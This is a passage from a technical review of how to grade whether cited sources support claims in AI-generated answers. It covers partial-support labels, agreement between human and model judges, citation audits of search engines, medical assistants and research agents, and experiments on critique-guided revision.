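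To see whose labels were better, Thakur and colleagues drew 15 disagreements between GPT-4o and the original judge per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. On the 22 topics where the original judge had not seen the model's labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original judge in 31%. On the other 14 topics, the figures were 52% and 37%.

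Sampling only disagreements is a fair way to find out which of two judges is closer to a third, because pairs on which the two agree don't affect the comparison. But it doesn't measure how accurate either judge is, and it makes the published kappas for this sample hard to interpret. For example, the kappa of −0.03 between the two people isn't comparable with the 0.33 above, because the sample leaves out every pair on which the original judge and GPT-4o agreed.

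The sample gives a rough upper limit on how often two people would agree. On the 44% of pairs where the original judge and GPT-4o disagreed, the second person matched the original judge 31% of the time. Even if the second person had agreed with both on all the remaining pairs, the two people would have matched on only 0.44 × 0.31 + 0.56, or about 70%, of all pairs. The same calculation for the second person and GPT-4o gives an upper limit of 78%. A model that matches a human judge 70% of the time on this task may therefore be doing as well as another person would.

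On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than the second person did (a kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29 on the from-scratch topics). Both models labelled about half of these pairs "partial", while the original judges labelled 47% "none" and the second person labelled 50% "full". Two models may overuse the same label, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Some disagreements had nothing to do with the scale. One answer said that the singer Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the human judge chose "none". The human judge chose "full" for another sentence, which described how Swift began dating Harry Styles, even though its passage doesn't mention him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o also made errors, such as treating police and security specialists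 as the same, or choosing "partial" because a passage was on the right theme.

More careful reading would fix errors like these, but whether others are errors at all depends on how strictly one reads. One sentence reported that "some partners" had taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the passage described only one partner doing so. Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's "partial" as a mistake, but it seems at least as defensible as "full" because the plural goes beyond the passage.

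### Scores for whole systems

Inconsistent labels can still be useful for comparing systems if the errors average out. The TREC study gives a citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, or (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. Weighted recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences, or (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5.

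These scores ranked the 45 submissions similarly whether the labels came from people or from GPT-4o. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, was above 0.79. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on about nine in ten pairs of submissions.

The absolute scores are less trustworthy, and the gap between the human judges and GPT-4o depends on how much partial support counts. When it counts as half, the human labels average 0.53 over all 6,742 pairs and GPT-4o's average 0.64, a gap of 11 points. The gap would be 5 points if partial support counted for nothing and 17 if it counted in full. Reporting only the average also hides large differences in quality, because a system whose citations all give partial support scores 0.5, the same as one where half the citations give full support and half give none. Publishing the share of citations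 at each level of support would avoid both problems.

### Studies with higher agreement

Other studies report much better agreement, but on easier questions. Bouke's study of context sensitivity reports agreement of 0.86 on a four-level scale and 0.94 when the levels are reduced to two. Three annotators, whose background Bouke doesn't describe, graded the returned passages for 120 supported sentences. They only had to decide whether the returned passage was the right one, and they never saw a sentence that nothing in the source supported. The figures show that people can grade evidence consistently when support exists and the passage is short. This is compatible with the TREC result, which covers whatever the systems cited.

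*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is a more comparable study because it split claims before anyone graded them. It used sentences from Wikipedia and the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 divided each sentence into smaller claims, three on average, and the researchers corrected the errors they found in the development and test sets. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then labelled each smaller claim as supported, partially supported or not supported, with five workers judging every example in those two sets. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that allows for more than two judges, was 0.62 on the development set.

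That is clearly better than 0.33, though the TREC figure compares people with a model and the WiCE figure compares people with one another. Splitting sentences into parts probably helped, because workers didn't have to decide whether a whole sentence was partially supported. Instead, a rule labels a sentence supported if all its parts are supported, not supported if none of them has any support, and partially supported otherwise.

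Splitting sentences into smaller claims made grading less difficult, but 18.2% of the smaller claims still had to be labeled partially supported, compared with 54.7% of the sentences that ended up with that label. On average, workers marked a quarter of the words in these partially supported smaller claims as unsupported. This suggests that graders could also record a degree of support by marking the faulty words and deriving the level from them. Unlike a "partial" label alone, the marked words would also show an editor where to start.

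The 54.7% applies only to a filtered set of Wikipedia sentences. Kamoi and colleagues left out sentences that yielded only one claim or more than six, and sentences in which an existing entailment model judged every part to be supported. Only 16.3% remained, and the filters favored long sentences with some gap in their evidence.

### Partial support in binary datasets

Binary datasets such as AttributionBench count partial support as "not supported", and the effect of this rule depends on how common partial support is. The next table shows the distribution of labels in four sets. Its last column shows the balanced accuracy a verifier would score under this rule if it accepted every partly supported claim but made no other mistakes.

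| Labels | Full | Partial | None | Partial as a share of "not supported" | Balanced accuracy of the lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% | 82% | 59% |
| WiCE smaller claims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 41% | 79% |
| TREC, people from scratch | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 41% | 79% |
| Search-engine citations | 52.2% | 11.4% | 36.4% | 24% | 88% |

The same verifier would look excellent on search-engine citations and barely better than guessing on WiCE sentences. A low WiCE score may therefore mean that a model misses small gaps in support, or only that nobody instructed it to count them as failures.

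Kamoi and colleagues test models on this strict binary task, although they fine-tune their own models on all three labels. They point out that ordinary entailment datasets would label both partly supported and unsupported claims "neutral", which is little help to someone who has to fix the text.

### Labels for kinds of failure

Some schemes classify claims by what is wrong with them rather than by how much support is missing. AttrScore, which has a fine-tuned version that did well on AttributionBench, sorts claims into attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory. Dammu and colleagues use the same labels. The benchmark CAQA has four: supportive, partially supportive, contradictory and irrelevant. The claim that 60% of participants "significantly" improved would be extrapolatory in AttrScore and partially supportive in CAQA. If the source gave the figure as 20%, the natural label in either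 scheme would be "contradictory".

For an agent, knowing how a claim fails may be more useful than knowing how much it fails, because different failures need different fixes. A contradicted figure needs replacing with the one in the source, a qualifier that the source lacks can be deleted, and an irrelevant source calls for another search. But these labels have borderline cases too. A long sentence can have one part that the source supports, another that it contradicts and a third that it doesn't mention. Each part then needs its own label, because neither "partial" nor a single kind of failure describes the whole sentence.

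Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, object to both binary and three-level support as measures of citation quality. They propose judging a citation together with the user's question, the whole answer and all the passages the system retrieved. This makes sense for rating a search product, because a citation can fully support its sentence and still be a poor choice if the system retrieved a better source and didn't cite it. For repairing a claim, however, the main question is still whether the source supports it, and a broader measure of quality gives judges more to disagree about.

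### How well scores separate the levels

Support levels can also test how well a model separates each level from the others, which binary labels can't. Zhang and colleagues ran existing verifiers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from search engines. People had labelled each pair with one of the three levels. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each pair of levels.

| Score | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none |
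|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | 92.6% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| AlignScore | 90.8% | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| SummaC, trained version | 85.0% | 78.7% | 61.8% |
| BERTScore | 91.6% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| BARTScore | 87.4% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for one of three levels | 57.8% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5, asked for a number from 0 to 1 | 54.8% | 54.1% | 51.6% |

The entailment models AutoAIS, AlignScore and SummaC are all weakest at telling partial support from none, as expected of models trained to recognise only full support. For example, the page cited for the test statement "Love leads to growth while being in love is about ownership" supports only the first half. AutoAIS gave the statement a score of 0.0004, which is a very good estimate of the probability of full support but doesn't show that half of the statement is worth keeping.

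BERTScore compares the words of the two texts using numerical representations of their meaning, and doesn't test for support. Yet it was the best at separating partial support from none, perhaps because a page that supports half of a sentence usually shares more of its vocabulary than an irrelevant page does. It was much worse than AutoAIS at separating full from partial support, where a single word can decide the label. A developer who wants three levels could therefore combine the two, using an entailment score to identify full support and a similarity score to separate partial support from none.

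However, the setup may have favored similarity scores. Most of the cited pages were too long for the models, so Zhang and colleagues cut them into chunks of up to 150 words. For the supported statements, they picked the chunks containing sentences that people had marked as evidence. Such chunks are likely to resemble the statement closely, and in ordinary use no one has marked the evidence for the verifier.

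Prompted models may still be able to grade support, despite the near-random results for GPT-3.5. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's verdicts on the search-engine claims in AttributionBench correspond to a ROC-AUC of about 65%, even though the negative class included partly supported claims. The prompt or the way the texts were cut may explain some of the difference between this result and the near-random ones.

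Newer models are also considerably better. Treating GPT-4o's three labels in the TREC study as scores and the human labels as correct, its ROC-AUC, calculated from the table of label combinations, is 82% for full against none, 68% for full against partial and 69% for partial against none. The texts are different and the human labels are unreliable, so only the pattern is comparable. GPT-4o is far above chance on all three distinctions, but the two that involve partial support remain much harder than full against none.

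Splitting sentences into smaller claims helps models as well as people. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the relevant evidence sentences from WiCE and asked whether they fully supported a claim. It was right on 92% of the smaller claims and 77% of the whole sentences, while people were right on 94% and 92%. In a separate test, splitting the sentences and combining the scores of their parts raised a mid-sized entailment model's ROC-AUC from 79% to 83%. Before correction, 8.6% of the automatically split sentences had a missing or distorted part. Even so, the most reliable way to get a support level from a model may be to collect strict binary verdicts on the parts and derive the level by rule.

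### Splitting the answer or the reference

A newer experiment, separate from the 2024 comparison of scores, appears to contradict this advice. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked recent models to label an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer. In one prompt, the model had to split the answer into atomic claims and check each against the reference. In another, it had a list of criteria and was not to split anything. In a third, it had to split the reference and check that the answer covered each part.

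The table shows how often the models gave the intended label on 400 answers to questions from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that take several facts to answer.

| Model | Splits the answer | Judges the answer whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer did worst with every model. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the "partial" answers this way, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

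But "partial" has an unusual meaning in this test. Zhang made the partial answers by keeping the first half of the facts in the correct one. Everything in such an answer may be true and backed by the reference, and it is "partial" only because it leaves something out. Most verifiers define support in a way that would make this answer fully supported, so a model that finds every claim in the reference and returns "supported" has made no mistake.

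Zhang tested this point by relabelling 60 of the answers by hand. Nine of the ten "partial" answers from ASQA became "supported". One of them correctly said that the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment on December 6, 1865, but left out its passage, which the reference also covered. On the original labels, GPT-4.1 graded 49 of the 60 answers correctly when it split the answer, 50 when it judged the answer whole and 56 when it split the reference. On the new labels the order reversed, with 54, 53 and 51 correct. The differences are small, and the labels come from one person, who may have seen the models' verdicts. Still, they show that the ranking depends on whether omissions count.

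The experiment also included TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions that conflict with the reference. On this dataset, splitting the answer worked slightly better than judging it whole for all four models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the difference was statistically significant for two of them. TruthfulQA is the part of the experiment closest to claim verification, and the results on it give no reason to avoid splitting.

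None of Zhang's datasets contains all three labels. TruthfulQA has no partial answers, while ASQA and the third set, QAMPARI, have no unsupported ones. The high scores therefore don't measure whether recent models can separate partial support from none, the distinction that most entailment models handled worst. The verdicts were fairly stable, though. In tests on 40 to 50 answers, adding a sentence of filler to the answer or an irrelevant notice to the reference changed at most 10% of verdicts.

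### Ranking answers instead of grading them

People who can't agree on where one level ends and the next begins may still agree on which of two answers is better. In *DiVA*, Huang, Yang and Arase (2026) used this idea to build a benchmark of 1,679 questions, each with a correct, an intermediate and an incorrect answer. A language model sorted the answers into these categories, and three graduate students checked the order. The researchers discarded a question if at least two of the students thought the order was wrong.

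Agreement among the students was only 64.8%, although they just had to confirm or reject a proposed order. Ranking didn't make the middle category easy to judge. One example asks who was US president in the year Citibank was founded, which was 1812. The answers, from best to worst, are James Madison, James Monroe and Barack Obama. Monroe is closer in time than Obama, but a source that names Madison supports neither Monroe nor Obama. The scale measures how far an answer is from the truth, not how much of it a source supports.

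The DiVA verifier searches for evidence and condenses what it finds, and a part of the model trained for scoring then produces a number. Training uses pairs of answers to the same question. If the better answer gets the score *s*₁ and the worse one *s*₂, the penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − (*s*₁ − *s*₂)).

The penalty is zero once the better answer scores at least 0.1 higher than the other. Training only requires people to say which answer is better, the kind of comparison they find easiest, without rating either one.

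On questions that need a single fact, the 7-billion-parameter version of DiVA reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.86. With three answers per question, that is equivalent to swapping two adjacent answers in roughly one question out of five and ordering the rest perfectly. The same underlying model scored 0.74 when it searched and then generated a verdict in words, and 0.60 when it used the trained score without searching. On questions that combine several facts, the scores were 0.75, 0.54 and 0.43, in the same order.

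Evidence therefore mattered more than the form of the output, but the trained score also helped. Part of that gain may come from training on pairs that a language model had judged in much the same way as the benchmark's answers were judged. The verifier that answered in words was not trained on those pairs. On long answers that people had graded for factual accuracy, tau was only 0.38 for this version of DiVA and 0.48 for a newer one with 4 billion parameters.

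### From order to probability

ROC-AUC and Kendall's tau measure only whether scores are in the right order. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every fully supported claim, 0.8 to every partly supported one and 0.7 to every unsupported one would get a perfect ROC-AUC for all three pairs of levels. But 0.8 and 0.7 would be badly wrong as probabilities of full support, because none of the claims with those scores is fully supported.

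DiVA's training doesn't give its scores a fixed meaning either, because adding 0.3 to all of them would leave every penalty unchanged. Zhang's prompts in the 2026 experiment called for a score as well as a verdict, but the results were based only on the verdict. None of these tests shows that a graded output is calibrated, although the choice between keeping, revising and deleting a claim depends on calibration.

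Researchers can calibrate a label by counting how often claims with that label turn out to be supported. The TREC counts allow this for GPT-4o, assuming the human labels are correct. Human judges judged fully supported 66% of the pairs that GPT-4o labelled "full", 25% of those it labelled "partial", and 8% of those it labelled "none".

With the penalties from the earlier example (10 for keeping an unsupported claim, 2 for deleting a supported one and 1 for revising), the best policy is to revise every claim GPT-4o labels "full" and delete the rest. The labels "partial" and "none" lead to the same action, so a binary verdict would work as well. Suppose readers also value the supported part of a flawed claim, so that deleting a partly supported claim carries a penalty of 1.5. For claims labelled "partial", the expected penalty is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.33 × 1.5, or 0.99, for deleting and 1 for revising.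 Even then, the program does about equally well whether it deletes or revises these claims.

This calculation may undervalue GPT-4o's labels, because the second person's judgments suggest that they are better than a comparison with the original human labels indicates. The middle label could also become more useful if "partial" were defined more clearly or if separate parts of the sentence received their own verdicts.

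## What audits of working systems find

A verdict of "partial" is useful only if systems often write claims that their sources partly support. Audits measure how often this happens by checking the citations that search engines, research agents and medical assistants attach to their answers.

The shares of partly supported and wholly unsupported claims limit what a third level can add. If a program deletes every claim that a perfect binary verifier flags, switching to a perfect three-level verifier affects only the partly supported claims, which the program can now revise instead. If the program revises every flagged claim, the switch affects only the wholly unsupported claims, which it can now delete. A developer can choose the better of these two policies in advance, so a third level adds little when either group is small.

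### Search engines in 2023

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Thirty-four crowd workers who had passed a qualification test graded each citation as giving full, partial or no support to its sentence. If a sentence had several citations, they also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the citations together fully supported it. Three workers judged each of 250 answers separately, and pairs of them agreed on about 82% of the support judgments.

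On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Bing Chat's citations were the most accurate (89.5%) and YouChat's the least (63.6%). YouChat also cited so rarely that only 11.1% of its sentences were fully supported.

Zhang and colleagues report that, of 12,681 pairs of statements and citations, 6,616 had full support, 1,445 had partial support and 4,620 had none. A perfect three-level verdict would therefore have changed how at most 11% of the citations were treated. Some of those needed no repair, because another citation covered the rest of the sentence.

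These counts don't fit the 74.5% very well, since full and partial support together make up only 63.6% of the pairs. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues calculate accuracy for each answer separately, so an answer with one good citation counts as much as an answer with ten bad ones. The workers could also mark a page as inaccessible, and the two studies may have treated those pages differently.

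An answer can be well supported by its citations and still not address the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution, which the cited pages supported but which didn't answer the question. Among the four engines, those with more accurate citations tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96), although four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

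### Medical answers

The crowd workers needed about four minutes per answer, and later audits mostly use a language model as the judge. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate (a medical reference site) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five systems answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements and judged whether each source supported each statement. The verdicts were binary, and a statement passed if any source in the answer supported it.

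Between about 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the system, contained at least one unsupported statement. GPT-4 with web search did best, but around 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one of them. If its answers were of similar length, about two fifths of the statements in those flawed answers were supported. Many answers would therefore be labelled "partial" if each were judged as a whole, but binary verdicts on individual statements already show which statements need work.

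Three doctors checked the judge, GPT-4, on 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on average. This comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is less erratic than a single doctor's.

If the 12% error rate applied to statements as well and all the errors went in one direction, the true share of unsupported statements could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Because one supporting source is enough, the judge also has several chances to wrongly accept an unsupported statement.

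Some medical audits report much better results, but they apply easier tests. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from a clinical assistant and confirmed none as fabricated, but they checked only whether the sources existed. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* reports that 95.8% of GPT-4's real references supported the content. That seems a looser test than checking every statement, and the figure excludes the 383 of 3,250 references that didn't exist.

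### Research agents

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its cited page, and a language model gave binary verdicts on whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A fact scored 0 if the page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. People reviewed 50 to 100 of these verdicts to calibrate the judging model, but this is not an independent test of its accuracy.

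For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were relevant. Factual support was lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The binary verdicts suggest only an upper limit on the rate of partial support. A page that supports just part of a sentence should count as relevant but fail the factual check, so partial support should be no more common than relevant pages that fail the check. The gap between the relevance rate and the factual check's pass rate ranges from 19 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 49 for GPT-5 Mini. It also includes relevant pages that support nothing in the sentence, so partial support could be far less common.

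Onweller and colleagues then varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches, for two of the agents. The table gives the share of citations with factual support for five of the seven settings.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 to 150 calls was 42 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 fell 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6 only 22. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the agents still find suitable pages but make more factual mistakes when they have to combine many of them.

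The scoring method could explain part of the fall. The judge compares a sentence with one cited page at a time, so it fails sentences that only several pages together can support, and an agent that has read more pages may write more such sentences. The program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even those the agent took from elsewhere. To separate these cases from real mistakes, an audit would need three support levels and a joint verdict on all of a sentence's citations, both of which Liu and colleagues collected.

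The judge's errors could also shift every rate in the table. Suppose citations actually support 80% of a report's sentences. At the error rates Leung and colleagues found in their comparison of citation judges, GPT-5.4-mini would mark 68% as supported and GPT-OSS-120B would mark 43%. Constant error rates wouldn't create a false decline, though, so the trend is more reliable than the individual rates.

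### Quotes behind clinical claims

Partial support is far more common when the source is a short quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. A program checked that the quote appeared in the guideline, allowing for small differences in formatting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the quotes alone fully supported the claim, partially supported it, did not support it or contradicted it.

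Claude Opus 5 gave accurate quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. For example, it recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation", and its quote supported the aspirin but not the starting time. Across all the models, 7,049 claims had an accurate quote, and 43% of these had partial support, ranging from 21% for GPT-5-mini to 66% for Kimi K3.

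A three-level verdict would add almost nothing here. Only 120 of the claims were unsupported or contradicted, so 96% of the claims that a strict binary verifier should flag were partly supported. A program that treated every flagged claim as partly supported would seldom be wrong.

This conclusion depends on the judge, as the results from two alternative judges on the same claims show.

| Judge | Full | Partial | None or contradicted |
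|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 42.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.0% | 45.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 43.3% | 48.1% | 8.6% |

On the same claims and quotes, changing the judge to Grok 4.3 lowers the rate of full support by 12 points and makes the lowest group five times as large. The third level then adds more information.

Two of the researchers also labelled 70 claims without seeing DeepSeek's verdicts. Their agreement with DeepSeek (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was much higher than the 0.33 between people and GPT-4o in the TREC study. Short quotes probably made the task easier, and the two researchers knew the definitions well. They accepted all 30 of DeepSeek's "full" verdicts but raised four or five of its 30 "partial" verdicts to "full". If the same proportion holds for all the claims, the true rate of full support is about 62%. Thirty "partial" verdicts are too few to settle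 the figure, but they suggest that DeepSeek was slightly too strict and Grok 4.3 probably more so.

Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that the models had read. Zhang, Chen and colleagues took the 2,607 partly supported claims that went beyond their quotes and had DeepSeek search those sections for the missing support. It returned an accurate quote for 94% of the claims. This figure may overstate how much support it found, because the follow-up check confirmed only that the quote was in the guideline, not that it supported the claim.

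The original instructions asked for a short quote. When the researchers instead asked for one that supported every point in the claim, the rate of full support rose by an average of 11.3 points. Some claims were therefore only partially supported because of the quotes the models chose, and these claims may have needed no correction.

### Answers from many tools

*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' answers to 198 questions from users of cryptocurrency tools. The agents could search the web and query market databases. A language model split their answers into atomic claims and labelled each one "exact" if a tool's output directly supported it, "derived" if it followed from the outputs by simple reasoning, or "fabricated" if no output supported it.

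Across five models, 62% to 75% of the claims were exact, 23% to 33% were derived and only 1.2% to 5.5% were fabricated. A derived claim is inferred from tool outputs and fully supported by them. For example, if a tool gives a price of $100 for Monday and $110 for Tuesday, the claim that the price rose by 10% is derived. The scheme has no label for half-supported claims, so the results don't include a rate for them.

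This study and the audit of research agents both tested GPT-5.2. Eswaran and colleagues classed 1.6% of its claims as fabricated, while Onweller and colleagues found that 41% of its citations lacked factual support. The two studies used different questions, judges and tests. A claim passes Eswaran's test if any material the agent retrieved supports it, but passes Onweller's only if the cited page does. An agent can take a fact from one page and cite another, and the claim then needs a new citation but no rewording.

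A verifier that accepts support from any source can also miss conflicts between sources. In one example from Eswaran and colleagues, an answer gives a token's highest price as $0.195 while another tool reports $0.1812. Such a verifier would pass the first figure without flagging the second. Humans checked the model's ratings of answer quality and its detection of broader errors such as this one. The reported checks did not cover how the model sorted claims, so the low rates of fabrication depend on the model's own judgment.

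### From a rate to a useful verdict

In the clinical study, an agent that deleted every detail missing from a quote would remove many details that the guideline supports. A longer quote would fix those claims and keep the details. Even when it is correct, the label "partial" doesn't distinguish these claims from ones where the model invented the detail.

*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes a more detailed audit. Two reviewers divided 96 answers about cancer patients' records between them and graded the citations as giving full, partial or no support. When support was incomplete, they also checked whether the system had retrieved a relevant document without citing it, and classified the cause of the failure.

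To measure how often a more detailed verdict would lead to a better answer, researchers have to give the same agent the same flawed claims with different amounts of feedback and compare its revisions. They can't work this out from the share of claims that are partially supported.

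## Experiments on how much detail a correction needs

A fair test of detailed feedback keeps the flagged text the same and changes only what the reviser (the model that rewrites the text) is told about the errors. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*. They used MiniCheck to choose which summaries to revise. Some revisers then received only an instruction to correct the summary, while others also received a written critique. The critiques helped small models considerably. They helped GPT-4 little on short summaries, and whether they helped it on longer ones depends on the measure.

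### Detection, critique and refinement

The full method has three steps:

1. MiniCheck judges each sentence of a summary against the source document. If every sentence passes, the summary stays as it is.
2. For each flagged sentence, a language model writes a critique that names the faulty words, explains the error and suggests a fix.
3. The reviser receives the document, the summary and all the critiques, and makes as few changes as it can.

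Each critique is therefore a structured diagnosis, much like SEVA's in the running example about 60% of participants.

The detection-only version skips the second step. The reviser is instructed to remove any factual inconsistencies from the summary, but it isn't shown which sentence MiniCheck flagged. The experiment therefore compares one binary verdict on a whole summary with a full diagnosis of each flagged sentence. It doesn't test an obvious intermediate option, which is to give the reviser only MiniCheck's verdict on each sentence.

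The test texts were 267 summaries of broadcast interviews from a dataset called TofuEval, about 50 words long on average, and 272 longer summaries from UltraChat, about 230 words long. Wadhwa and colleagues used GPT-4 without further training, and fine-tuned two small Llama models on critiques and revisions that GPT-4 had written. They measured the results in four ways:

- AlignScore gain is the revised text's AlignScore minus the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
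- GPT-4 rating gain is the change in a factual consistency rating from 1 to 5. GPT-4 rates the original and the revision separately.
- The win rate is the share of texts for which GPT-4 scores the revision above the original when it sees both together. Most of the rest are ties, because many texts don't change.
- MiniCheck gain is the rise, in percentage points, in the share of texts that MiniCheck accepts.

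| Data and reviser | Feedback | AlignScore gain | GPT-4 rating gain | Win rate | MiniCheck gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, fine-tuned Llama 3 | Detection only | 0.05 | 0.19 | 9% | 7.5 |
| | With critique | 0.08 | 0.33 | 17% | 22.1 |
| TofuEval, GPT-4 | Detection only | 0.11 | 0.47 | 19% | 17.2 |
| | With critique | 0.10 | 0.53 | 21% | 19.9 |
| UltraChat, fine-tuned Llama 3 | Detection only | 0.00 | 0.08 | 3% | 4.4 |
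| | With critique | 0.06 | 0.04 | 14% | 23.9 |
| UltraChat, GPT-4 | Detection only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 19% | 5.5 |
| | With critique | 0.07 | 0.21 | 18% | 22.8 |

On TofuEval, critiques may have helped Llama 3 mostly by making it edit more often. MiniCheck flagged about half of the summaries. Llama 3 changed nearly all of the flagged summaries when it had critiques, but only about half without them, copying the rest. Dividing the AlignScore gain by the share of summaries changed gives 0.20 per edited summary without critiques and 0.16 with them. The edits made without critiques weren't necessarily better, because Llama 3 may have edited only the easiest cases. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that fine-tuning without critiques tended to teach the models to copy.

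On UltraChat, the detection-only Llama 3 left about four fifths of the flagged texts unchanged. This copying doesn't fully explain the result, because the edits the model made to the rest also barely raised their AlignScore.

GPT-4 gives a cleaner comparison, because it changed almost the same share of texts with and without critiques. On TofuEval, the critiques made little difference. GPT-4's average rating rose from about 4.5 to 4.94 with detection alone and to 4.97 with critiques, but detection alone had left almost no room for improvement on this measure. On UltraChat, results were better with critiques on AlignScore and MiniCheck, but slightly better with detection alone on both GPT-4 measures. An advantage for critiques would make sense on these texts, because a reviser that doesn't know which sentence is wrong has about four times as much text to search.

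The binary verdict itself had a large effect on GPT-4. Without MiniCheck, GPT-4 was told to correct any inconsistencies and otherwise copy the text. It left 66% of the TofuEval summaries and 87% of the UltraChat ones unchanged, and AlignScore rose by only 0.03 and 0.01. With MiniCheck's verdicts, AlignScore rose by 0.11 and 0.04. On TofuEval, then, GPT-4 could correct many errors once it had to make an edit, even without being told where they were.

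GPT-4 also did well without MiniCheck, when it critiqued every sentence. AlignScore rose by 0.10 on TofuEval and 0.09 on UltraChat, and the critiques identified 76% of the errors that people had described in TofuEval, compared with 61% when MiniCheck chose the sentences. But GPT-4 then changed more than 90% of the texts, including many that needed no correction. The small fine-tuned Llama critics needed MiniCheck because without it they answered "no error" almost every time. For GPT-4, MiniCheck mainly prevented unnecessary edits, but it also filtered out some sentences that contained real errors.

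### MiniCheck as both detector and judge

The MiniCheck measure is partly circular because the same model chose the texts to revise and scored the results. The comparison still has some value, since both versions of the method start from the same flagged texts, but it favors the critiques.

On TofuEval, 46% of the sentences that MiniCheck rejected were consistent with the source, according to human annotators. A reviser that rewords one of these sentences until MiniCheck accepts it gets credit for a correction, although the sentence had no error. MiniCheck also missed 36% of the sentences with errors, and fixing those gets no credit. The critiques direct the reviser to exactly the sentences that MiniCheck rejected. Without critiques, a reviser might fix a real error elsewhere and rightly leave a wrongly rejected sentence alone, but the measure would count this as a failure.

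The share of texts that MiniCheck accepts can be a misleading measure, as Llama 2's results on UltraChat show. With critiques, the fine-tuned model raised that share by 21.3 percentage points, but GPT-4's average rating of the same texts fell by 0.10. GPT-4 scored 9% of the revisions below the original and 7% above it.

The other measures are less circular but not ideal. GPT-4 judged its own revisions and those of models trained on its output. AlignScore was not used to choose or write any of the revisions, so it is the best of the four for this comparison, despite its odd errors with numbers and spelling. None of the four uses human judgments of whether the source supports the revised text.

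### Location, reason and fix

Wadhwa and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 critic to output only the faulty words. They gave this output to a Llama 3 reviser that had not been fine-tuned and compared its revisions with those made from full critiques.

| Data | Critique | AlignScore gain | GPT-4 rating gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval | Location only | 0.08 | 0.19 | 13% |
| | Location, reason and fix | 0.10 | 0.39 | 16% |
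| UltraChat | Location only | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% |
| | Location, reason and fix | 0.08 | 0.19 | 18% |

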